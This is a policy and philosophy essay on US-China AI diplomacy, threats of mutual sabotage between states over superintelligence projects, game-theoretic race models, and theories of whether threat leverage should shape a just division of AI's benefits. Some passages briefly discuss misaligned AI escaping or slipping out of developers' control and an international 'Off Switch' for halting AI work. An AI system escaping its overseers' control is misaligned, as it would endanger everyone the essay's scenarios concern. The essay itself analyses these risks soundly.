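The United States and China have so far announced no agreement that divides the gains from AI or limits how fast either may develop it. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, and officials held the first round during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

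Just before his Washington summit with Xi later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). The summit still produced a little more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American account), with the next exchange in November.

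The channel could help prevent one danger of mutual sabotage, that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

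Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips.

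Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Forethought expects both sides to want insurance against losing under roughly this kind of uncertainty, yet each government seems to prefer its chances in the race.

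The United States and China have done better with short trade agreements. Their current truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If either side breaks it, the other can bring back its tariffs or rare-earth controls within weeks.

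## Would mutual sabotage keep power divided among several states?

The trade truce between the United States and China has held so far partly because each can quickly start hurting the other again. Threats to sabotage AI projects could restrain both countries in the same way, without a treaty. As long as nobody dared to build superintelligence, power would stay divided among several states.

A standoff of this kind would last only if each state could see its rivals' projects and had some way to attack them, and if none could shield its own. A state would also have to lose more by having its project destroyed than by giving it up, since otherwise it might as well go ahead and hope the project survived.

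Outsiders can find today's large data centres but can't easily tell what goes on inside them, and a leader could in time spread out or harden its sites. For mutual sabotage to keep working, states might therefore have to leave their sites exposed on purpose. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, point out that security at AI projects would have to keep out terrorists while still letting rival governments look in and interfere. They suggest a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines, and even ask whether states could acceptably do something like putting bombs under each other's data centres. A leading state would have little reason to accept such terms unless it got something in return.

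### Is giving up a project any better than losing it?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises the objection that a leader loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged. Similarly, one of MIRI's conditions for deterrence is that the threatened loss must be larger than what the other side hopes to gain.

In the earlier example of a veto, the leader got 80 units if it became dominant and 30 if it stayed roughly where it is today. Suppose sabotage works 90% of the time and the leader loses only the project when it does. Going ahead is then worth 35 units on average, while giving up is worth 30, so the leader goes ahead. To be deterred, it would have to expect to lose at least another 5.6 units when sabotage succeeds, for instance through ruined chips or damage from a wider conflict. If sabotage worked only half the time, that extra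 loss would have to be at least 50 units.

Rivals could also deter the leader by rewarding restraint. When sabotage works half the time, going ahead is worth 55 units to the leader on average, so a settlement worth slightly more than 55 would be enough to stop it without extra punishment. The objection is therefore strongest against a standoff in which the leader gets nothing for holding back.

In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could also block the attack. The threat of sabotage, which is meant to make the leader stop, might therefore make it hurry.

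### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides ready to strike first. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because nobody could be sure when a rival's AI had become dangerous.

He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and above all make their AI industries hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict. Mueller co-wrote the original critique with two others.

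This would suit the leader better than its rivals. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment lets one state dominate the rest. If he is right, a trailing state hardly needs the ability to block the leader's projects. But if progress is sudden, that state will have helped protect those projects from its own sabotage, and can rely only on the leader's promises and whatever nuclear weapons it has.

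Hardening could also leave the trailing state to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles at another country, the unstable situation that Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned about in *Against racing to AGI*. If Mazarr is also right about the limits of conventional weapons, China's only effective threat against a hardened American AI industry would be a nuclear one, which few American leaders would believe.

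Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers, like poor visibility, come from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. In their view, talks about escalation and inspections can only reduce the dangers, and a secretive race between heavily protected projects would be worse.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the motive for sabotage, but it doesn't settle whether states should leave their projects exposed. Exposure makes a small attack more likely, while hardening makes attacks rarer but more violent, because fewer weapons would work. The better choice depends on how well governments can keep small attacks from escalating, which nobody has tested with AI.

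How aggressively governments act also depends on what they believe about AI. A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think change will be fast and the first mover's lead will last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

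Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams playing governments sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI when they thought they were falling behind. Players risk nothing, so they may be bolder than real governments. Still, the same belief that would make a sabotage threat credible also makes war most likely. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing holds that belief yet, which would explain why there is little sign of a standoff today.

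### Models of a race between two states

Several researchers have used game theory to study whether rivals would restrain themselves. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each side does better by acting against the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

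Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each get 10 units if they leave each other alone and 4 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. Each country then does better by committing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4.

Root finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium even though cooperation would bring the most growth. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, the chance of a pre-emptive strike, or repeated play. The last result is surprising because repetition usually lets players punish cheating, but it would make sense if one breakthrough could end the game before any punishment arrived. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to others.

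Root's result supports only half of the case for MAIM. It suggests that rivals would attack each other's projects, but MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of attack alone would be enough. Constant sabotage might also keep power divided, but with serious harm to everyone.

In an earlier model for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that a shared danger can make restraint stable. If the expected harm from a misaligned AGI (one with goals its makers did not intend) is greater than the advantage of being first, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

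*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, comes to the opposite conclusion for a race that is already under way. In his model, the first of two states to deploy AGI wins a prize worth V and the other gets nothing. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D. Deploying it costs I. The expected payoffs are:

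Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

A disaster would hurt both states equally no matter who caused it, so the harm, D, doesn't affect whether a state would rather deploy first or come second. It prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose the prize (V) is worth 50 units, the AGI has an 80% chance (π) of being safe, a disaster would set each state back 200 units, and deployment costs 10 (I). Deploying first is then worth −10 and coming second −40, so both states race even though each expects a net loss from deploying.

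Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5 units. If the loss from a disaster were 400 instead of 200, the range would extend to 112.5, so a greater danger traps the states over a wider range of prizes without slowing them down.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. In the original example, if it thinks the rival has only a 60% chance of building a safe AGI, coming second is worth −80, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 30 units to 70.

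A short version of the argument, written for the Lowy Institute, concludes that deterrence can't save states from this trap. But the model rests on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible, partly because a state can influence what its opponent does.

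Sabotage is one way to do this, and the model leaves it out. Suppose each state gets 0 if nobody deploys, and one state relies on sabotage instead of racing. If sabotage doesn't itself lower that state's payoff, it is better than deploying first when it works more than 75% of the time. If the loss from a disaster is 400 instead of 200, the threshold falls to 37.5%. The size of the disaster matters again because a successful attack prevents the disaster altogether. The model therefore shows why a state might refuse to wait without acting, but it doesn't show that a standoff would fail.

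Tan suggests two ways out of the race. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage, which suits companies better than states, since no court could make a dominant state pay. The other is to guarantee the runner-up a share of the prize. If the prize is worth 50 units and the chance of safety is 80%, a share of 37.5% is enough. The winner can then expect 25 units from a safe AGI and the loser 15, and the difference only just covers the cost of deploying. A trailing state could therefore argue, without threatening anyone, that giving it a large share would make everyone safer. But it would still need some assurance that the winner would hand over that share.

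### Five rivals instead of one

These models have two players, but a leader may have to worry about several rivals. Suppose five rivals each have an independent 20% chance of finding the leader's project intolerable and attacking it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one attacks is about 67%.

Mistakes also multiply. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance of attacking a harmless project because it looks dangerous:

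| Number of rivals | Chance that at least one attacks a dangerous project | Chance that at least one attacks a harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 8 | 83% | 34% |

The last row corresponds to the eight nuclear powers that trail the United States.

More rivals can make deterrence much stronger. In the earlier example, the leader gets 80 units if it becomes dominant and 30 if an attack stops it. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of attacking and every attack succeeds, going ahead against one rival is worth 70 units on average, so the leader would turn down a settlement worth 55. Against five rivals, going ahead is worth only about 46 units, so the leader would accept the settlement.

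But having more rivals also puts a harmless project in more danger. If each rival has a 5% chance of mistakenly attacking it every year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is 40% with one rival and 92% with five. The leader would also find it harder to tell who had attacked, and might retaliate against the wrong country. A standoff among many states could therefore break down over a harmless project even if it deterred bids for dominance very well.

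Real rivals would not decide independently. If all five relied on the same satellite pictures or the same leaked document, they would tend to be alarmed together or not at all. At the extreme, if they always reached the same conclusion, the chance of an attack would be 20% with five rivals, the same as with one.

The rivals might also leave the attack to each other. Stopping the leader would benefit all of them, but only the attacker would face retaliation, so Russia and China might well each hope that the other would take the risk. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each rival gains 10 units if somebody stops the project, and an attacker loses 5. A single rival would certainly attack. With several identical rivals, each attacks just often enough to leave the others indifferent between attacking and waiting. The chance that at least one attacks is then 75% with two rivals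 and 58% with five.

Buying off several rivals is harder than buying off one. If five rivals each have an independent 20% chance of attacking, a deal with one of them reduces the chance of at least one attack from 67% to 59%. If the leader has already settled with four, a deal with the fifth reduces that chance from 20% to zero. Each rival therefore has a reason to settle last and ask for more. The leader could avoid this by offering all of them the same terms at once, to take effect only if everyone signed, but then any one of them could block the deal.

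### A stalemate or a settlement?

A standoff that prevents superintelligence from being built divides power only in the sense that no state takes all of it. In the veto example, the trailing state has 20 units in a stalemate but would get 45 from a settlement, because only a settlement produces the technology that brings new income and access to space.

MAIM directly supports only the stalemate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that states might later share the benefits of a supervised intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja add only that deterrence could push reluctant states into arrangements that benefit everyone. Neither account specifies what each state would get.

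Moving from mutual sabotage to joint development would be difficult even though both sides would gain. To develop superintelligence jointly, the trailing state would have to allow the project it had been threatening to destroy, and trust that the leading state wouldn't later take it over. Without that trust, a government might prefer 20 units it could be sure of to 45 it had only been promised.

The stalemate would not keep the balance of power fixed either. Sabotage threats aimed at an intelligence recursion would leave states free to use less advanced AI in factories, laboratories and armies. If the leader's economy grew by 5% a year and its rival's by 2%, the ratio of the leader's economy to its rival's would rise by almost 80% over 20 years, without either state doing anything that would provoke sabotage. The leader might eventually be able to protect its projects well enough to ignore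 the threat.

### How a standoff could end

Barnett and Scher give the fullest account of how such a standoff might develop. They call it Threat of Sabotage and say it may be the default, but they are very unsure how stable it would be. They think stability depends on how well states can see and sabotage each other's projects, and on the *breakout time*, meaning how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals must be able to notice and respond within that time.

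Breakout time is likely to shrink as methods improve. Suppose it is two years at first and halves every two years, while rivals need six months to notice a project and stop it. After four years, breakout would also take six months, leaving rivals no time to spare. If dismantling half of their AI chips doubled the breakout time, states could extend the standoff by two years. Barnett and Scher compare such cuts to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries scrapped existing warships. But they warn that a state with AI systems able to automate AI research might break out very quickly even with few chips. States might then have to delete those systems, and it would be hard to check that nobody had kept a copy.

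The saboteurs could also run out of methods, because each attack exposes a weakness that the victim can repair. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of working methods would eventually fall to zero. Covert methods would probably fail first, leaving the missile strikes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum feared, so the standoff could become more dangerous just before it stopped working.

The standoff could also succeed politically and still end in disaster. Even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither sought dominance, both might rush to build superintelligence to make money, and one of them might lose control of it.

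Barnett and Scher would prefer states to use the standoff to build what they call an *Off Switch*, the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They rate the risks of this and three other paths:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful values or regimes becoming permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
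| American government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, whose institute already favours a halt. They assume that an Off Switch would work, although they admit it would be difficult to build. But even someone who doubts the ratings could agree that a sabotage standoff carries a high risk of war, since it relies on states being ready to attack each other.

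The change could happen gradually, because both arrangements need states to monitor each other's chips and be able to stop a dangerous project. Under an Off Switch, a state that saw something alarming could call for an inspection before sending hackers or missiles. Barnett and Scher think the halt that followed might last for decades. They say sharing AI's benefits is one of the things that might persuade states to make the change, but they leave the question of how to share them to further research.

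## Should leverage from threats count in a just division?

If rival states agreed to share the benefits of AI, they would still need a rule for dividing them. Nash's solution gives a larger share to a state that can do more harm, and it may predict well what hard bargainers would accept. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such a division could also be just.

### Two musicians in adjoining flats

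Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, imagined two neighbours who can hear each other practise. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each would most like to play alone. If they can't agree, both may end up playing at once. Matthew prefers that to silence, but Luke would rather have silence.

Braithwaite wanted to divide the evenings fairly. Like Nash, he worked out how each man would do compared with the other if they fought it out, and then let both gain from that point. By his calculation, Matthew plays on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke gets (about 60% of the time), because a breakdown would hurt Matthew less.

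In *Justice as Fairness*, the philosopher John Rawls (1958) objected to Braithwaite's reasoning by changing the instruments in his example. In Rawls's version, Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas at the same time. Luke has nothing to threaten Matthew with, so by Braithwaite's reasoning it is fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes. Rawls concluded, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness."

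Rawls thought the mathematics might well describe how amoral egoists behave, but he objected that Braithwaite took the two men's preferences and positions as given and went straight to the division. In Rawls's own procedure, people first agree on general principles for judging complaints. These principles bind them in future situations they can't foresee, so nobody can choose one merely because it suits his present position. Rawls compares this to designing a practice in which your enemy will assign you your place.

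Rawls allows that the "persons" in his account may be nations. A government that didn't know whether it would lead or trail in AI would probably reject a rule that rewarded the better saboteur, much as it might use an early agreement to insure itself against falling behind. But Rawls also assumes the parties are equal enough in power that none can normally dominate the others. A state far ahead in AI would not meet this condition and would already know which principles favoured it.

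### Why threats might have to count

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that the power to harm makes people roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by scheming in secret or joining with others. He added that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace has to treat them as equals. Nuclear weapons create a similar equality between otherwise very unequal states. North Korea, for example, could kill millions of people in a country hundreds of times richer.

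Hobbes also thought that promises made out of fear are binding where there is no government to forbid them. A man who promises a robber a ransom must pay it, and a weak prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one must keep it. On this view, a leader that promised a share of its income to stop a sabotage campaign would owe the money.

But Hobbes's equality lasts only as long as the weak can kill the strong. He wrote that anyone with irresistible power would naturally rule over everyone. He had God in mind, but the same reasoning would apply to a state that had made itself safe from retaliation.

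The economist James Buchanan took a similar starting point in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He imagined people without law who divide their effort between producing goods, stealing them and guarding them. Eventually nobody can do better by changing this mix, and Buchanan called the resulting division of goods the *natural distribution*. Everyone can then gain by agreeing to disarm and respect property, because they no longer waste effort on theft and defence. Buchanan thought that any agreement had to start from the natural distribution because people would not accept less than they could get without one, but he didn't claim that this distribution was just.

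His argument also has a practical side. Even if a wise judge thought 12.5 units was a fair share for the trailing state, a settlement at 12.5 would probably collapse if, as in the earlier example, the state could expect 20 from attempting sabotage.

This practical argument is strong, but it supports a claim about prudence rather than justice. Parents may be wise to pay a kidnapper without thinking the kidnapper deserves the money. The argument also gives the trailing state no lasting claim. If the leader later hardens its data centres and the expected value of an attack falls to 5 units, the same argument would justify cutting the trailing state's share.

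Buchanan accepted the harsher consequence that, if the strong are strong enough, the weak might agree to something like slavery in return for a little more than bare subsistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* notes that many thinkers reject such contracts even when both sides gain from them, which suggests that mutual benefit alone doesn't make a deal just.

### Removing threats from the starting point

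The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove coercion from bargaining. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that a fair bargain must start from a position in which nobody has gained by making others worse off. He tested for this by comparing each party's situation with what it would have been if the other party had been absent. The parties correct for any such gains before dividing what cooperation adds.

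Gauthier's correction applies to both sides. In the running example, the leader expects 80 units without a deal and the trailing state 5. Suppose the leader gained 10 of its units by forcing the trailing state out of orbits it was already using, and the trailing state lost the same amount. The corrected starting point is 70 and 15. Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains, like Nash's, splits them equally when the total is freely divisible, so the leader gets 77.5 and the trailing state 22.5. The trailing state recovers the 10 units that the leader took by force, but gains nothing by threatening sabotage.

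Claims to space that nobody uses yet are harder to judge. A leader that took most of the solar system would leave its rival no poorer today, but permanently excluding the rival could still make it worse off than if the leader had never existed, because the rival might have reached the same resources itself a century later. A state with no prospect of a space programme would have a weaker claim under this test, and might have to argue that it would have reached those resources eventually.

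Gauthier excludes coercion mainly because people won't willingly keep a bargain based on it. In his story, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, since the masters save the cost of guards and the slaves are no longer whipped. Once free, however, the former slaves see no reason to serve. A leader in the AI race that had agreed to pay only because of sabotage would likewise see no reason to pay once nobody could sabotage it.

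But a strong state may have no selfish reason to accept Gauthier's starting point. He argued that it is rational to be someone who keeps fair agreements with others who do the same, even when cheating would bring more benefit, because such people get more chances to cooperate. This argument is weakest when one state dominates, which is when the losing states most need it, because a dominant state would need little future cooperation from anyone.

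Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, thought that theories of this kind were trying to do two incompatible things. In *Theories of Justice* (1989) he separated *justice as mutual advantage*, in which people accept rules because each does better than without them, from *justice as impartiality*, in which they look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The no-agreement outcome has to matter under mutual advantage, since a party that could do better by fighting has no reason to comply, but the ability to wreck an agreement is irrelevant to a fair share under impartiality.

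Barry preferred impartiality, but it depends on powerful people caring about what they can justify to others. Governments sometimes do care, but the history of nuclear diplomacy gives little reason to expect it when control of the long-term future is at stake.

### Do rules that discount threats reduce arming?

Even purely selfish states might want a rule that gives threats little weight, because rewarding threats encourages wasteful spending. In the earlier investment example, the trailing state wasted 5 units on a sabotage capacity.

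*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) examines how much this waste depends on the rule for dividing the prize. In the model, two parties dispute a piece of land. Each can use its workers to produce goods or to make guns. The parties then either fight for all the land, with more guns giving a better chance of winning, or divide it by a rule both expected from the start. They prefer to divide it, because extra land is worth less to a party that already has a lot.

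The *split-the-surplus* rule gives both sides equal gains over what they would expect from fighting. The *equal-sacrifice* rule has each side give up the same amount compared with the best it could hope for in a deal. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule falls between the two. If the parties are identical, each gets half the land under all three rules, so their guns gain them nothing in the end. But they make the most guns under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, and both are better off with fewer guns.

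When the parties split the surplus, an extra gun directly raises its owner's claim, while both parties bear the loss of production. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, the gun lowers the best outcome its owner could hope for, because it leaves fewer workers to produce goods. It helps its owner only indirectly, by lowering the opponent's best outcome. The parties therefore have less reason to arm under equal sacrifice, though they still do.

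This gives selfish states a reason to support a norm against threats. Suppose such a norm halved what the trailing state in the investment example could gain from any given threat. The trailing state would then cut its spending on sabotage from 5 units to about 2, as much as it did with hardening, without the leader paying for hardening.

The proof covers only identical parties, though, and an AI leader and its rivals may be very unequal. In numerical tests, Anbarci and colleagues found that the ranking held when the parties differed moderately, but that when they differed greatly, the two sides might not prefer the same rule. A weak state whose main asset was its power to do harm would lose from a norm that gave that power less weight, even if the norm reduced waste overall.

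Split-the-surplus and equal sacrifice also give different divisions only if extra resources become less valuable to a party as it gets more of them. In the example of 100 units that both states value equally, the two rules give the same division, so switching between them would not discourage either state from arming.

A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds trade between the parties. If the gains from trade are large enough, at least one of the other rules can support peace without arming, whereas Nash's rule always leads to some arming. A leader whose machines made everything it needed would gain little from trade, so this result probably applies best before the leader pulls far ahead.

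### Can defence be separated from extortion?

Many people would count threats that protect a state but not those that only extract something from others. A threat to retaliate against an invader would then support a state's claim to its own territory, but a threat to fill the lower orbits with debris would not entitle it to anything. States would also have more reason to build defences than weapons that protect nobody.

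Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) gives a way to distinguish threats from offers. A proposal is a threat if it would make someone worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would make them better off. A shopkeeper who offers to sell you bread isn't coercing you, even if you'll go hungry without it, because he wouldn't normally give it away. A gunman who demands your wallet in exchange for your life is threatening you, because you could normally expect to keep both.

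Nozick noted that "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since the owner should not be beating anyone. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one may be whichever the person receiving the proposal prefers.

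A demand for a tenth of the leader's factory income, backed by nuclear missiles, is extortion on either baseline, because the leader could expect to keep both its income and its cities. A warning to retaliate against an invader is different, because an invader should expect the victim to fight back.

When the threat is to sabotage an AI project, the just division depends much more on the baseline. If the leader is entitled to build superintelligence and use the advantage as it likes, the trailing state's share in the running example is 12.5 units. If no state is entitled to dominate the others, bargaining starts from roughly today's position and the share is 45, the same as with a successful veto. The choice of baseline therefore changes the share more than the sabotage threat did, which raised it only to 30.

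Nozick's suggestion doesn't settle which baseline to use, because the states make proposals to each other and prefer different baselines. Choosing one first requires deciding whether a bid for dominance wrongs the states it would dominate.

### Is sabotage coercion or self-defence?

MAIM's critics and supporters disagree on this question. Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to preserve some balance of power. They think sabotage can be a proportionate response to a bid for complete power.

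Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument if the project would give one state control over all the others. A state may protect itself before it is helpless. The risk that the developer loses control of the system strengthens the argument, since even the developer's allies never agreed to it.

But a rival would usually have to act before it could know any of this. International law permits self-defence against an armed attack, but lawyers disagree about when a state may act before an attack occurs. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, claiming self-defence on the grounds that the reactor would be used to make nuclear weapons. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. An AI project would be harder to classify than a reactor, since the same data centre could be used to develop medicines or design weapons.

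The saboteur's terms for stopping also help show whether its threat is defensive. The threat looks defensive if the saboteur would stop once inspectors confirmed that the leader had ended the dangerous work, but demanding payment even after the danger had passed would be extortion.

The hardest case is a trailing state that agrees to let the project go ahead in return for a share of the benefits. If it has a right not to be dominated, it can reasonably ask for compensation for giving up that protection. In the running example, its share is 45 units. It needs 20 of them to be as well off as it is today, and the other 25 are half of what the joint project adds. A leader could accept the duty to compensate and still argue that its own research produced most of those gains.

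The legality of the threat could also affect whether the leader kept the deal. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained through an unlawful threat of force. Hobbes would have held the leader to a promise made under such a threat, but modern law might release the leader from it. A trailing state that wanted a lasting settlement would therefore do well to base its claim on a right that others recognised, and to say as little as possible about what it could destroy.

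### What threats could cost if states carried them out

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to discourage threats that doesn't depend on who deserves what. They are fairly hopeful about trade between groups with different values. For example, environmentalists might keep the Earth wild while people who want as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted.

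Threats could undo this. In one of their examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he does, she uses them for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

Carrying out even a few such threats could cause very large losses, because many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones. Suppose people use 98% of the available resources to produce good things and 2% to carry out threats. The result is worth 96 out of a possible 100 if good and bad count equally, but only 18 if each unit of harm counts 40 times as much as a unit of good. If 30% of resources went into carrying out threats, most of the value would be lost even with equal weights, since 70 minus 30 leaves 40.

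MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so extortion could gradually transfer resources to people with worse values even if nobody carried out a threat. They doubt that a legal system against threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. They also admit that they have not studied the subject closely, and that little public research exists, partly because publishing it might give people ideas. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill writes that threats could easily make the future worse than nothing if they aren't prevented.

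Their argument is a reason to prevent threats, but it doesn't follow that a leader should refuse every demand. Suppose rivals would make ten serious threats a century and carry out none if leaders always gave in, but would make two and carry out one if leaders always refused. Refusing would then prevent eight threats but lead to one disaster, which could be worthwhile if the threats were of ransomware but terrible if they were of nuclear war. The leader could make both threats and disasters less likely by giving rivals a reasonable share before they threatened anything.

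### States that can threaten nobody

Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, which have little power to do harm, fare very differently under these views, as the running example shows:

| View | Trailing state that can sabotage the leader | Trailing state that can do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| All threats count | 30 | 8.5 if the leader could seize its territory at some cost, and nothing if it could do so freely |
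| Nobody may gain by making others worse off | 12.5, plus anything the leader took by force | The same |
| Defensive threats count, and no state may seek dominance | 45 | 45 if the right counts, but 12.5 or less if only the ability to defend it does |
| Impartial principles | Depends on its people's claims | The same |

The third row shows a problem with the middle position. If defensive threats count because they protect a right, an unarmed country with the same right should get the same share. If they count only because a country can carry them out, the position is much closer to Hobbes's than its supporters might want.

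Impartial principles would change who gets what far more than any adjustment to Nash's formula would. Dividing the benefits equally among the world's people, for example, would give Brazil about 2.6% and North Korea about 0.3%, although only North Korea has nuclear weapons. Rawls would allow an unequal division if every party gained from the inequality. The state leading in AI could therefore claim more if a larger share gave it a reason to develop AI that benefited everyone, but not merely because nobody could stop it.

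A country without leverage would still depend on the leader to accept these principles. The leader might be more generous if it were very rich, since it could give away a lot with little effect on its own wealth. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give about $50 billion a year to charity, only around 6% of what their fortunes could earn. Even so, a small percentage of an enormously larger economy could be worth more than everything a country like Brazil produces today.

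### People not yet born

Nearly everyone who might live in the long-term future has no bargaining power, because people who don't exist yet can't sabotage a data centre, refuse to trade or complain about a treaty. Under justice as mutual advantage, they seem to have no claim. Gauthier tried to include them by noting that each generation overlaps and cooperates with the next, forming a chain from the living to the distant future. But the chain is weak, because a government could use up or sign away resources that would matter only centuries after everyone it bargained with had died.

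An impartial view can include future generations more easily. Rawls later proposed choosing principles without knowing which generation one belongs to, which would rule out sacrificing future generations for the benefit of the present one. It would also count against threats of nuclear war, since future generations would bear much of the damage and have no part in the settlement the threat was meant to improve.

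Future people would have to rely on the living to bargain for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much moral progress came from groups that protested and organised on their own behalf, which the unborn can't do. They think a minority who cared about future people could still secure some protection for them, if this required little sacrifice from others. But that minority would also be easier to extort, because anyone able to threaten future people could demand concessions in return for leaving them alone.
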